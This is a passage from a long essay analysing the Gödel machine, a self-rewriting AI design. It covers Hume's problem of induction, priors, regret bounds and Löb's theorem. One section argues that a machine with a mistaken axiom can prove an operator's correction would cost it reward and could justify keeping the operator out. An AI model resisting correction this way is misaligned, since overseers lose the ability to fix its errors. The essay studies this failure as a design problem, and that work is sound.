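This probability is extremely small but not zero, so there is no contradiction. Because the axiom makes the presses independent, the machine can still prove that press 151 has a 99 per cent chance of paying, and it could prove the same about the next press after 5,000 misses.

A machine with the constant-chance axiom, which starts from a uniform prior over the rate, does better. By Laplace's rule, it would give press 151 a probability of

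$$\frac{100+1}{150+2} = \frac{101}{152} \approx 0.66$$

If another source yields 0.8 units per cycle, this machine would rank that source above the lever after the 25th miss, when its estimate for the lever falls to 101/127, or about 0.795. The machine with the fixed rate would always rank the lever higher.

The uniform prior still assumes that the chance of a payment never changes. Most people who saw 100 payments followed by 50 misses would conclude that the lever had broken. The machine can't represent this possibility, so it attributes both streaks to luck and estimates that the lever pays about two-thirds of the time. Its estimate would fall below one half only after 101 misses.

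A little doubt in the axioms would fix this. Suppose the builder assigns a probability of one in a million to the lever jamming for good after press 100, and the rest to the fixed rate of 0.99. Each miss is 100 times more likely if the lever has jammed. After three misses, the two possibilities are about equally likely, and after five, a jam is about 10,000 times more likely. The builder only has to give a jam some nonzero probability, even a small one. But to do that, the builder must either think of jams or use a prior broad enough to include them.

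### Axioms the machine can't correct

Even after the lever has missed 50 times, the machine can replace the fixed rate only if it proves from its old axioms that the replacement is better.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and considers replacing its axiom with the uniform prior. With the new prior, it would leave the lever for the source that yields 0.8 units per cycle. According to the old axiom, pressing the lever for 1,000 cycles is worth 990 units and the other source is worth only 800. The machine can therefore prove that it would lose 190 units by making the correction, which gives it an apparently good reason to keep the mistaken axiom.

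The machine has some protection from bad axioms because its initial policy, *e*(1), doesn't have to use them. If *e*(1) is an ordinary learning algorithm, it would stop pressing the lever after enough misses, so the machine may do well as long as it keeps *e*(1). But the axiom also implies that stopping is a mistake. Once the proof searcher proves this, the machine can justify replacing *e*(1) with a policy that keeps pressing.

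The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the general problem in October 2004, in the same exchange as Yudkowsky's electric shock example. Dai was defending the Gödel machine against Yudkowsky's doubts about whether it could justify rewriting its proof verifier, but he conceded that the axioms might contain bugs with unintended consequences, "which the AI would not be able to fix". His example was a carelessly defined utility function, and he said he didn't see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI. He thought the Gödel machine had inherited this problem from AIXI and that Schmidhuber hadn't addressed it.

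Yudkowsky agreed about the problem, calling it "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell" (Friendly AI was his name for AI whose behaviour would be good for people). But he thought it hardly fair to criticize Schmidhuber for it "unless he's planning to actually build a Godel Machine". This is a fair defence of a theoretical paper, but it doesn't address Dai's complaint, and it became weaker once Steunebrink, in Schmidhuber's group, began building a Gödel machine.

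Schmidhuber's requirement that a new utility function be better according to the old one doesn't answer the complaint either, because it protects a bad utility function from correction just as it protects a good one from corruption.

Machines that don't use proofs can have the same problem. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, distinguishes flaws that a self-improving AI will tend to correct from flaws it will tend to preserve. An AI that plays poker badly has a reason to improve. But an AI with a strange prior will use that prior to judge any proposed replacement, so it will normally want its successors to have the same prior, updated on the evidence. The entry treats utility functions the same way.

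A commenter on the entry suggests building AI systems that defer to human judgement about their priors, so that the builders don't have to get everything right at the start. Another participant replies that this may only move the unsolved problems into the system's model of human judgement. For a Gödel machine, the builder would also have to make sure the axioms favour deference. A machine with the fixed-rate axiom can prove that it would end up 190 units worse off if an operator installed the uniform prior. If it can find a way to keep the operator out with little loss, it can justify doing so.

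### Axioms too weak to prove anything

A cautious builder might try to avoid these problems by assuming almost nothing. The axioms could state only that the environment is computable, and a target theorem could require a rewrite to be better in every computable environment that fits the record. These axioms are much less likely to be false, but the machine can prove hardly anything from them.

For any rewrite that would at some point change the machine's outputs, there is a computable environment that stops giving reward as soon as the outputs differ from those of the old code. This environment contains a copy of the old code to compare against, and it sends whatever inputs make the old and new code behave differently. The rewrite is therefore not better in every computable environment, and if the axiom system A is sound, it can't prove that it is.

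The same obstacle appears in a result about learning agents in general. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this to policies that make random choices. The proof uses "buddy environments", which reward one policy and punish the others. Neither work applies the result to the Gödel machine's target theorem, but a proof that a rewrite is better in every computable environment would contradict it, by showing that the old policy isn't Pareto optimal.

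The machine can still justify a few rewrites. A rewrite that leaves every output and its timing unchanged satisfies the relaxed target theorem. It can also satisfy the strict one if the reward axioms penalise computation and the new code uses fewer penalised instructions. But the machine can't prove that it should delete its proof searcher to give *e*(1) more time, because *e*(1) would then produce its outputs sooner, so it will keep devoting time to a search that can never improve its behaviour.

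In this case the target theorem is false, because it covers environments in which the rewrite does harm. The obstacle therefore differs from the unprovable truths of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and stronger axioms for arithmetic wouldn't remove it. The builder has to exclude the harmful environments or give them weights.

Extreme caution can also let the machine justify any rewrite, if the builder uses the relaxed target theorem. Suppose that utility is worst-case reward over all computable environments, that rewards can't be negative, and that computation doesn't reduce utility. In one of those environments the machine gets no further reward whatever it does, so the worst case is zero whether it switches or continues. Every rewrite is then "no worse" than leaving the code alone, including one that erases it. With the strict theorem, the machine would never rewrite itself, because no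 rewrite is better.

Weighting environments by program length, as the universal prior does, usually eases the problem, because an environment that contains a copy of the machine's software needs a long program. But Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of weights can bring the problem back. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of its weight to an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy. Until then, this environment makes exactly the same predictions as an ordinary universal prior, so an agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against that environment.

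The construction has a parameter ε, which can be as small as the designer likes. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives about 99 per cent of the weight to the punishing environment for as long as it follows the policy. Departing from the policy is then worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.0099$$

The agent will follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. It would stay with a policy that earns 2 per cent of the maximum even if another would earn the maximum. The dogmatic prior is still a universal prior because it gives some weight to every computable environment.

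Leike and Hutter's result is about AIXI, but a Gödel machine would have a similar problem if its builder wrote the same weights into A, because it would be comparing the same kind of weighted averages. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can alleviate AIXI's problem. A Gödel machine's *e*(1) could also explore, but with a dogmatic prior the machine might be able to prove that it should stop exploring.

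### The trade-off between strong and weak axioms

Stronger axioms let the machine justify more rewrites, but they are also more likely to be false. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) makes a similar observation about policies. A policy based on a closer estimate of the true environment does better in that environment than one based on a broad mixture, but it probably does worse in others.

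Some improvements would be out of reach even if the builder knew everything about the environment. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always gives an answer can accept every improvement to another program and reject every other change. Suppose the current program prints 0, and printing 1 would be an improvement. They construct a candidate that runs the deciding program on the candidate's own code. If the deciding program accepts the candidate, it prints 0, so accepting it was a mistake. If the deciding program rejects the candidate, it prints 1, so an improvement was missed.

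A Gödel machine with sound axioms can miss good changes but doesn't accept bad ones, as Schmidhuber intended. With false axioms it can make both errors. The machine whose axioms assume a fixed rate of 0.99 would accept a permanent pressing loop and reject the uniform prior. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proofs with statistical evidence, but still has to balance wrongly accepted changes against missed improvements and the resources used for checking.

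The lever gives a simple version of the builder's choice. It has paid 100 times, 1,000 cycles remain, and the present policy earns half a unit per cycle elsewhere. Besides a lever that keeps paying and one that has jammed, suppose there might be a trap, in which the next press pays nothing and shuts off the other source for good. The table shows what three machines would actually earn:

| Axioms | What the machine does | Lever keeps paying | Lever has jammed | Trap |
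| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every press pays | Presses until the end | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The lever keeps paying or has jammed, with equal weight | Presses, but returns to the other source after a miss | 1,000 | 499.5 | 0 |
| Any computable environment, without weights | Keeps its present policy | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A machine with the second set of axioms earns as much as one with the strongest axioms if the lever works, and almost as much as one with the weakest if the lever has jammed. That makes the second set look like the best compromise, but it leaves out the trap. In the trap case, the machine that could prove nothing does best.

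A builder who includes the trap must decide how much weight to give it. If the other two possibilities share the remaining weight equally, pressing until the first miss is better than the present policy only if the trap's weight is below about one third. The 100 payments don't help the builder set that weight, because all three possibilities would have produced them.

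## Can the assumption be justified without arguing in a circle?

The builder has to decide how much weight to give the trap before the machine starts, and the payments so far have no bearing on that decision. Philosophers have proposed several ways to defend such an assumption against Hume, and these defenses differ in what they would let a Gödel machine prove.

### Justified relative to a prior

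One answer is to stop looking for a prior that reason alone could establish. Henderson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned that search. Many prefer the view of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. The axioms of probability require those degrees to be consistent with one another, but no starting opinion is unreasonable in itself. Colin Howson applied this view to Hume's problem. He held that inductive reasoning is justified to the extent that it is sound given suitable premises, one of which is an empirical assumption contained in the prior.

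A Gödel machine reasons this way. It deduces what follows from its axioms and records, but it has no argument for the axioms themselves.

De Finetti also showed how simple the empirical assumption can be. A sequence of payments and misses is exchangeable for someone who considers every ordering of the same payments and misses equally likely. He proved that anyone who treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable must reason as if every press had the same unknown chance of paying. Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural formal version of Hume's principle that the future resembles the past. Being certain that a lever pays on the first 100 presses and never again violates exchangeability, because it makes 100 payments followed by a miss certain and a miss followed by 100 payments impossible.

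But exchangeability leaves open how fast to learn. In a family of rules that Carnap studied, the probability of a payment after *N* presses, of which *P* paid, is

$$\frac{P+k}{N+2k}$$

where *k* can be any positive number. Laplace's rule is the case *k* = 1. After 100 payments in 100 presses, the next payment has a probability of 0.99 if *k* is 1, 0.67 if *k* is 100 and 0.502 if *k* is 10,000. If another source yields 0.8 units per cycle, a machine with *k* = 1 can prove that it should move to the lever, and a machine with *k* = 100 can prove that it should stay away.

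The conditional view avoids Hume's circle because it doesn't try to establish the premise. Wesley Salmon objected that a related proposal, which rests science on postulates nobody can justify, makes scientific method a matter of faith. Howson could answer that logic doesn't supply a detective's premises either. This is a good answer if the goal is to say what sound reasoning is. However, the builder has to install one value of *k*, and the conditional view doesn't help the builder choose it.

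P. F. Strawson thought that the demand for a further justification was confused. He argued that being reasonable means proportioning belief to evidence, so asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether a country's whole legal system is legal. He may be right about the word "reasonable", but a target theorem is about reward, so the machine needs a premise about whether induction will go on succeeding. Strawson himself granted that this is a question of contingent fact.

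### A loop that survives self-examination

Most people who trust experience would say that it has served them well. Yudkowsky defends this kind of answer in a 2008 essay, which the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Problem of Induction* quotes at length. He expects the future to resemble the past at the simplest and most stable level he can identify, because this rule has usually worked. He can see why the rule would work in a simple universe, and how evolution might have produced a brain that follows it. He admits that these reasons form a loop, but he thinks a loop in which a mind examines its own way of reasoning differs from ordinary circular logic. He wrote in a follow-up that he had not yet formalized the difference.

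A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, while a rule-circular argument uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. Some philosophers, including David Papineau, consider only premise-circularity vicious. Deduction seems to be in the same position as induction here, because adding premises doesn't help someone who won't apply modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts both of these premises but refuses to conclude Q. Achilles persuades it to accept another premise, that if both are true then Q is true, and the tortoise still refuses.

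A Gödel machine has modus ponens built in as a rule, and a builder might add induction as another rule. The machine could then infer "press 101 will pay" from "all of the first 100 presses paid" without an environment axiom. But the rules of inference are as much a part of A as the axioms are, so the builder would still be making the assumption, as a rule instead of an axiom. As with an axiom, a miss on press 101 would contradict a theorem.

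Salmon tested rule-circular arguments on a reasoner who expects the opposite of what has usually happened. Suppose a machine reverses Laplace's rule, so its probability for the next payment is the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of presses plus two. After 100 payments, it gives press 101 a 1/102 chance of paying. It has predicted a miss on each of the last 99 presses and has been wrong every time. But when it applies the same rule to those 99 failures, it gives its next prediction a 100/101 chance of success. Yudkowsky imagines that such minds, asked why they keep priors that never work, would cite the past failures as their reason.

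If the counter-inductive machine's predictions started coming true, its own rule would soon give it a reason to expect failure. It can therefore approve of its method only while the method does badly, whereas an inductive reasoner can succeed and approve of its own method for as long as the world stays regular. That is an advantage in a method one hopes to keep using, but it doesn't settle which reasoner is right about press 101.

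Self-approval is even less informative for a machine that maximizes expected utility. Like the machine with the fixed rate of 0.99, it evaluates any replacement for its prior using that same prior, so it automatically approves of itself.

A loop of reasons also can't serve as a proof, because each line of a proof may depend only on earlier lines. According to *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, Yudkowsky in effect adds an axiom that we live in a universe where induction works. His loop may still help the builder who chooses the axiom. Papineau claims only that we can use such arguments to check whether our beliefs are consistent with one another, but a builder whose trust in experience failed that check would have reason to worry. But the machine receives the axiom without the reflection that led to it.

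### Conjectures without induction

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that nobody can justify induction, but he argued that science doesn't use it. On his account, scientists make bold conjectures and then try to refute them. If a theory implies that press 101 will produce a reward and it doesn't, deduction alone shows that the theory is false. A Gödel machine could do this without any environment axiom, by reading the result with *state2theorem* and proving that not every press produces a reward.

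But refutation doesn't give the machine a reason to rewrite itself. After 100 payments, "every press pays" and "only the first 100 presses pay" are both unrefuted, but only the first supports pressing again. Henderson reports Salmon's objection that a purely deductive method gives no reason to prefer one such theory to the other, so it can't guide practical decisions. Popper did rank unrefuted theories by how well tests had corroborated them, but it is doubtful that someone who acts on this ranking is using only deduction.

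*Dissolving the Problem of Induction* defends a version of Popper's view from the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Fabric of Reality*. Deutsch argues that good theories are explanations, and that we can't remove their predictions about the future without spoiling what they explain. On this view, the theory that the lever stops after press 100 would be a bad one unless it included something to explain the change, such as a roll of 100 coins. The post concedes that this reasoning relies on Occam's razor. One commenter replies that the problem of "grue" therefore returns, since someone has to choose the language in which the simplicity of explanations is judged.

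Another commenter objects that long before anyone had a theory of biochemistry, our ancestors needed to know that a berry that had made them sick one day would make them sick the next. The post's author answers that such guesses are usually good because our best theories describe a world with many causes that stay the same over time. The commenter asks how we know that they will stay the same tomorrow. The commenter has the stronger argument, because the author's answer assumes the regularity that Hume asked about.

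A Popperian could still treat a rewrite as an experiment. The builder would add the best unrefuted theory to A as a conjecture, and the machine would act on it until a prediction failed, then delete it. Schmidhuber's design doesn't include this deletion step, but a builder could add it to keep one failed prediction from making every statement provable. This works only if the machine can still change course after the refutation, which it can't do if it has replaced all its software with a pressing loop. In the trap case, the press that refutes the theory also shuts off the other source of reward.

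### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach also accepted Hume's argument, but he thought we could still show that induction will succeed if any method can. He compared us to a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

Reichenbach's version of induction, the straight rule, is to expect the frequency of an event to stay close to what it has been so far. If a lever has paid on 60 of 100 presses, we estimate that it pays 60 per cent of the time, and we adjust the estimate after further presses. If the frequency approaches a limit, the estimates will eventually get as close to that limit as we like and stay there. Reichenbach thought that if there is no limit, every method will fail, so we lose nothing by using the straight rule.

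But some sequences whose frequencies have no limit are easy to predict. Suppose a lever pays once, misses twice, pays four times, misses eight times, and continues with each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of payments keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, yet a short program predicts the result of every press. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this kind of objection the most destructive.

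The argument also doesn't restrict what we predict in the short run. Someone who estimates zero for the first million presses and then adopts the straight rule has the same long-run guarantee as Reichenbach. A Gödel machine with 1,000 cycles left can't use such a guarantee, since any results from 1,000 presses are compatible with any limit.

Reichenbach advised a fisherman in unexplored waters to cast his net, because he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't. Marc Lange objects that this assumes the fisherman loses nothing by casting. But each time the machine presses the lever, it gives up half a unit it could have earned elsewhere, and if the lever is a trap, it loses everything with one press.

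### Meta-induction

Reichenbach considered the possibility that a clairvoyant might predict what the straight rule can't. He replied that we could track her successes and come to trust her by induction. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into a precise argument, using theorems from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. He distinguishes object-induction, which is induction about events, from meta-induction, which is induction about how well prediction methods have done.

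The argument has an analytic step and an empirical one. In the analytic step, a meta-inductivist has access to a finite pool of methods, which might include the straight rule, a horoscope and a clairvoyant. In each round she sees every method's prediction, makes her own, and then learns the outcome. Schurz wants to show that she can do nearly as well as the best method in the pool on every possible sequence of outcomes.

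She can't achieve this by copying whichever method has done best so far, because the lead may keep changing, and each new leader may fail as soon as she copies it. Any other rule for choosing between flat yes-or-no predictions can fail too. Suppose one method always predicts a payment and another always predicts a miss. A sequence that does the opposite of whatever she predicts makes her wrong every time, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. She can instead predict a weighted average, with more weight on methods that have done better. With suitable weights, the average does badly only when every method in the pool does badly.

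The empirical step is that object-induction has been the most successful method so far, so the meta-inductivist now gives it the most weight. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, focuses on whether this step transfers the justification to object-induction. Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument achieves a lot, but that at best it justifies following the inductive method for now. If horoscopes began to predict better, the same argument would favour horoscopes. The argument therefore wouldn't support a rewrite that permanently installed one inductive policy and deleted the alternatives.

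### A bound for every sequence of payoffs

A Gödel machine can use the theorems behind the analytic step directly. Suppose it has *m* strategies and *n* rounds, and every strategy has a payoff between 0 and 1 in each round. In each round the machine can divide its time between strategies, collect a share of each strategy's payoff equal to the share of time it gave that strategy, and see what each would have earned. Suppose also, for now, that the payoffs don't depend on what the machine does. Its regret is the total payoff of the best single strategy, *G*\*, minus its own total, *G*.

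The machine gives each strategy an initial weight of 1 and always divides its time among the strategies in proportion to their weights. When a strategy earns *g* in a round, the machine multiplies that strategy's weight by *e*^(η*g*), where η is a small positive number.

To bound the regret, we can follow the sum of the weights, which starts at *m*. By the end it is at least *e*^(η*G*\*), because the best strategy's weight alone is that large. But the sum can't grow much faster than the machine's own earnings. By an inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma, a round in which the machine earns *g* multiplies the sum by at most *e*^(η*g* + η²/8). The final sum is therefore at most *m* × *e*^(η*G* + *n*η²/8). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

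$$G^* - G \;\leq\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}$$

The right side is smallest when η is the square root of (8 ln *m*)/*n*, and the bound is then

$$G^* - G \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln m}$$

For two strategies and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59. The weighting rule that Schurz first discussed has a weaker guarantee, which Sterkenburg gives as √(*m*/*n*) per round, or about 141 over all 10,000 rounds.

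Suppose one strategy always presses the lever and the other always uses a source that yields half a unit per round. With η at about 0.0235, the machine would earn these approximate totals:

| Lever | Always press | Always use the other source | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays in every round | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,970 |
| Never pays | 0 | 5,000 | 4,970 |
| Pays for 5,000 rounds, then jams | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

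The proof doesn't depend on what the lever is likely to do. Any conclusion the machine draws without an assumption about future inputs must be true however those inputs turn out. The bound qualifies because it holds for every sequence of payoffs, but for the same reason it gives the machine no information about the next press.

For the same reason, the bound doesn't depend on a prior. David Wolpert, who helped to prove the "no free lunch" theorems, has claimed that Schurz's argument favours a prior on which all frequencies are equally likely, like the constant-chance axiom. Schurz (2023) denies this in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, arguing that his justification works even if all sequences are equally likely, as under the coin axiom. He is right that the bound would still hold, but there would be little to gain from it, since every way of predicting the lever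 would do equally well on average.

The last row of the table shows a weakness. When the lever jams, pressing is so far ahead that the mixture keeps pressing for nearly all of the next 5,000 rounds. Its regret is close to zero because both single strategies also earned 5,000, but a strategy that switched to the other source after the first miss would have earned about 7,500. If the builder adds that strategy to the pool, the regret bound rises only to about 74, so the machine is guaranteed to earn at least 7,425. Even with 1,000 strategies, the bound is only about 186. But the builder has to think of the strategy in time. In a follow-up subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz's justification needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new strategies are added to the pool along the way.

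### What the bound does for a target theorem

Suppose the machine now always uses the other source, and *switchprog* would install the mixture of the two strategies. To keep the comparison simple, suppose the switch takes no time and the searcher would find no other rewrite. The relaxed target theorem requires that switching be no worse than continuing. The bound doesn't establish this, and if the lever never pays, it is false, because the mixture earns about 30 units less. But the machine could prove a version with a tolerance of 59:

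$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'}),\, Env(t_1)] \;\geq\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'0'}),\, Env(t_1)] - 59$$

A builder who accepted this version would let the machine risk at most 59 units to gain up to about 5,000. However, a rewrite that wasted 59 units would pass the same test, and 100 such rewrites would waste 5,900. The builder could limit the total loss over the machine's whole life, but the machine would still need a reason to risk that loss on the lever, and the value of a chance at 5,000 units depends on a prior.

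The builder could also change the utility function to minus the largest regret that any sequence of rewards could cause, since Schmidhuber allows any utility function that a formula can express. If the machine always uses the other source, its largest possible regret is 10,000, which occurs when that source stops giving rewards immediately and the lever always gives one. For the mixture, the largest possible regret is at most 59. Since −59 is greater than −10,000, the machine can prove even the strict target theorem, with no axiom about how much reward either source will give. It couldn't do this when utility was worst-case reward, because in the worst environment it earns nothing whatever it does. The drawback is that regret compares the machine only with the strategies in the pool, so a mixture of two useless strategies has very little regret even though it earns very little reward.

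### When the environment reacts

The bound compares strategies on a single sequence of payoffs, which makes sense if the payoffs would have been the same whatever the machine did. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives the weather as an example of an environment that does not react to the player, and the stock market, where competitors respond, as one that does. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) points out that when the environment reacts, a player who had stuck to one action might have faced a different sequence of losses than a player who switched.

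In the trap, the mixture spends half its first round on the lever, which permanently shuts off the other source. Both strategies then have a payoff of zero in every later round. Measured on the payoffs that actually occurred, the machine's regret is less than one unit, well within the bound of 59, but it would have earned 5,000 if it had never touched the lever.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. Ordinary regret compares the player's total with what another strategy would have earned if the environment had still reacted to the player's original moves. A player can keep this kind of regret low just by making the alternatives look bad, as the machine did when it shut off the other source. The paper instead proposes policy regret, which compares the player's total with what the best strategy would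 have earned if the player had used it and the environment had reacted to it. A target theorem makes the same kind of comparison, because *u* covers everything that would follow from either switching or continuing.

No method can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, pressing in the first round shuts off all reward for good, and in another, not pressing in the first round does. Otherwise, each environment yields half a unit per round. Before the first round, the machine can't tell which environment it is in. Even if it chooses at random, in at least one of the two it has at least a 50 per cent chance of shutting off all reward, so its expected loss there over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,500 units. The loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a longer run doesn't help.

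The 2012 paper recovers a guarantee for environments with limited memory, in which payoffs depend only on the player's last few actions. The player repeats the same action for a batch of rounds, until earlier actions no longer affect the payoffs, and treats the batch as a single round. With this change, an algorithm whose regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, *n*, has a policy regret that grows like *n*^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, that is an increase from 100 to about 464.

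But limited memory is a premise about the environment, and the trap violates it because a single press has permanent effects. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory, and explicitly adds the condition that the opponent responds to the player's recent policies by a rule that doesn't change over time. A builder who wrote this into A would be assuming that the world will keep reacting as it has so far, which is Hume's uniformity principle again. Even the original bound of 59 supports the tolerant target theorem only if A contains an axiom that the machine's actions don't affect the payoffs on offer.

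### Are humans in the same position?

Schmidhuber doesn't offer any of these answers to Hume. He responds to worries about unprovable improvements by saying that humans can't do much about them either, and he makes similar comparisons about theorems that are hard to find and environments that no program can compute. The comparison is partly right for Hume's problem, since nobody has a non-circular proof that the lever will keep producing rewards. It would be unfair to reject the Gödel machine merely because its builder has to assume something about the future, since everyone who eats bread also assumes that it will nourish them as it did before.

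But people can do a great deal without a proof. Suppose a person and a machine are at identical levers that have each given a reward 100 times. If the machine's axioms allow every computable environment and give no weights, it can't justify pressing. The person has no better answer to Hume than the machine has, but she presses out of habit. She risks very little unless the lever is a trap, because she goes back to another source of reward after the first miss.

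A defender of the machine could say that its initial policy can also press out of habit, since only rewrites require proof. Schmidhuber might add that human habits are a kind of axiom. He suggests that people may prove to themselves that it is time to leave for the supermarket. When asked whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines, he answers that we don't know but that "they better be", and he notes that humans' initial system for handling uncertainty seems to differ substantially from standard logic and probability.

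If habits are axioms, though, people revise them in a way that a Gödel machine can't. A shopper who finds the supermarket closed at 8.15 several nights in a row stops expecting it to be open until 8.30. She doesn't have to prove first, from the belief that it is open until 8.30, that she would be better off without that belief. People also have to assume something about the future, so the machine's builder can be excused for doing the same. But that doesn't explain why every later change to the machine's code should need a proof from the builder's initial assumptions.

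## Must the machine also assume that its own proofs can be trusted?

A rewrite depends on an assumption about deduction as well as the builder's assumption about the future. If the new code includes a proof searcher, how well the machine does afterwards depends on what that searcher will prove and which further rewrites it will make. To judge the new code, the machine needs a reason to think that those later proofs will have true conclusions. It would need this even if it knew exactly how the lever worked.

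### Löb's theorem

Suppose the machine reasons in a formal system T that includes arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Trust in T is naturally expressed as □P → P, or "if T proves P, then P is true". Anyone who relies on T accepts this for every P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P.

His proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because T can check a finished proof.
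- (b) T proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then so is Y.
- (c) T proves □X → □□X, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

Gödel's method of coding also provides a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Now suppose T proves □P → P. T can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by (b).
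4. □L → □□L, by (c).
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. L, because line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. □L, from line 7 by (a).
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

By Löb's theorem, if T proved □P → P for every P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. In the lever example, suppose the axiom system A proved "if A proves that pressing is better than the other source, then pressing is better." A would then prove that pressing is better, regardless of its axioms about the lever. If A also proved the corresponding statement for the opposite conclusion, it would prove that conclusion too.

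The machine can still trust any particular proof. For any list of lines *t* and statement P, A proves "if *t* is a proof of P, then P". If *t* is a proof of P, then A proves P, and if it isn't, A can show this by checking the lines. In *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a commenter makes this point and adds that a machine considering a rewrite needs the claim for every proof its successor could produce. Löb's theorem prevents A from getting from the individual cases to that general claim.

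A finite lifetime makes the obstacle less absolute. If a successor can never produce a proof longer than 1,000 bits, it has only finitely many possible proofs, and A could in principle check them all. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of that length, so A would need a much shorter argument, and it might not find one in time.

The machine also usually can't work out in advance what its successor will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes the argument of *Vingean Reflection* by Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked there. They argue that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, and conclude that the agent has to reason about its successor abstractly. For example, it could reason that the successor will have proved that any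 action it takes is an improvement. But the machine can use this reason only if it trusts the successor's proofs.

### The 2004 dispute over proof verifiers

Yudkowsky raised the difficulty in October 2004, in the same mailing-list exchange as his electric shock example. He wrote that a Gödel machine that switches to a new proof verifier must first prove that if the new verifier accepts P, then P holds. Ben Goertzel suggested a weaker condition, that whenever the new verifier accepts P, either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted it. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the paper. He wrote that the purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine only has to show that the old and new provers have exactly the same theorems.

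Wei Dai's condition is often easy to meet. If the new verifier checks the same lines in a different order, the machine can compare the two programs and prove that they accept the same proofs. It needn't prove that any of the theorems are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. The new verifier adds no errors, since it can accept a falsehood only if the old one would have.

Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's design instead requires a proof that the rewrite has higher expected utility. A faster prover will find further rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they are, the machine would need to assume that its proof system works, and Yudkowsky didn't know how to add that assumption "without trashing the meta-system due to Godel and Lob".

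He was right about the design. The faster subroutine described earlier avoids the problem because the time it saves goes to *e*(1), which uses it to press the lever. If that time went to the proof search instead, the machine would have to show that proving theorems sooner is worth something.

Yudkowsky sketched a repair in which the machine applies two tests. For most rewrites, it would still have to prove higher expected utility, and the proof could assume that the verifier accepts only correct theorems. For a new verifier, it would have to prove only that the old verifier would accept everything the new one does. But the machine could then no longer rewrite every part of itself by the same criterion, and some parts, such as the interface between the verifier and the rest, would have to stay fixed. He warned that he hadn't formalized the idea and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw.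 He also wanted an AI that could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some classical proofs, but a machine with this repair could move to a more restrictive logic and never to a more permissive one.

Seven years later, the participants in *AI reflection problem* still disagreed about Wei Dai's answer. One called it correct. Another objected that a machine following it would choose actions that are good provided its own system is consistent. The machine could justify copying its prover but not this decision rule, because it can't prove that its system is consistent.

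According to a third paper, Schmidhuber's target theorem avoids some of the trouble by comparing the new design with the old one. If both contain the same prover, a doubt about the prover counts against both. Oddly, though, the machine might then be able to justify turning itself into a certain design but not building a separate machine of the same design to take over from it.

One participant would avoid the problem by keeping the prover fixed. A program M would search for proofs and replace only O, the program that acts on the world. M would never have to approve a new M, and it could work on making O better at modifying itself. More recently, a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, preferred a similar design, with a fixed "meta level" and a powerful AI beneath it. This design gives up Schmidhuber's hope of speeding up a very slow initial searcher. And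 if O contains a prover as strong as M and acts on its theorems, M again has to determine whether those theorems will be true.

### Agents that approve of their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, turned the difficulty into a mathematical problem. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to build such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem, and called this the Löbian obstacle.

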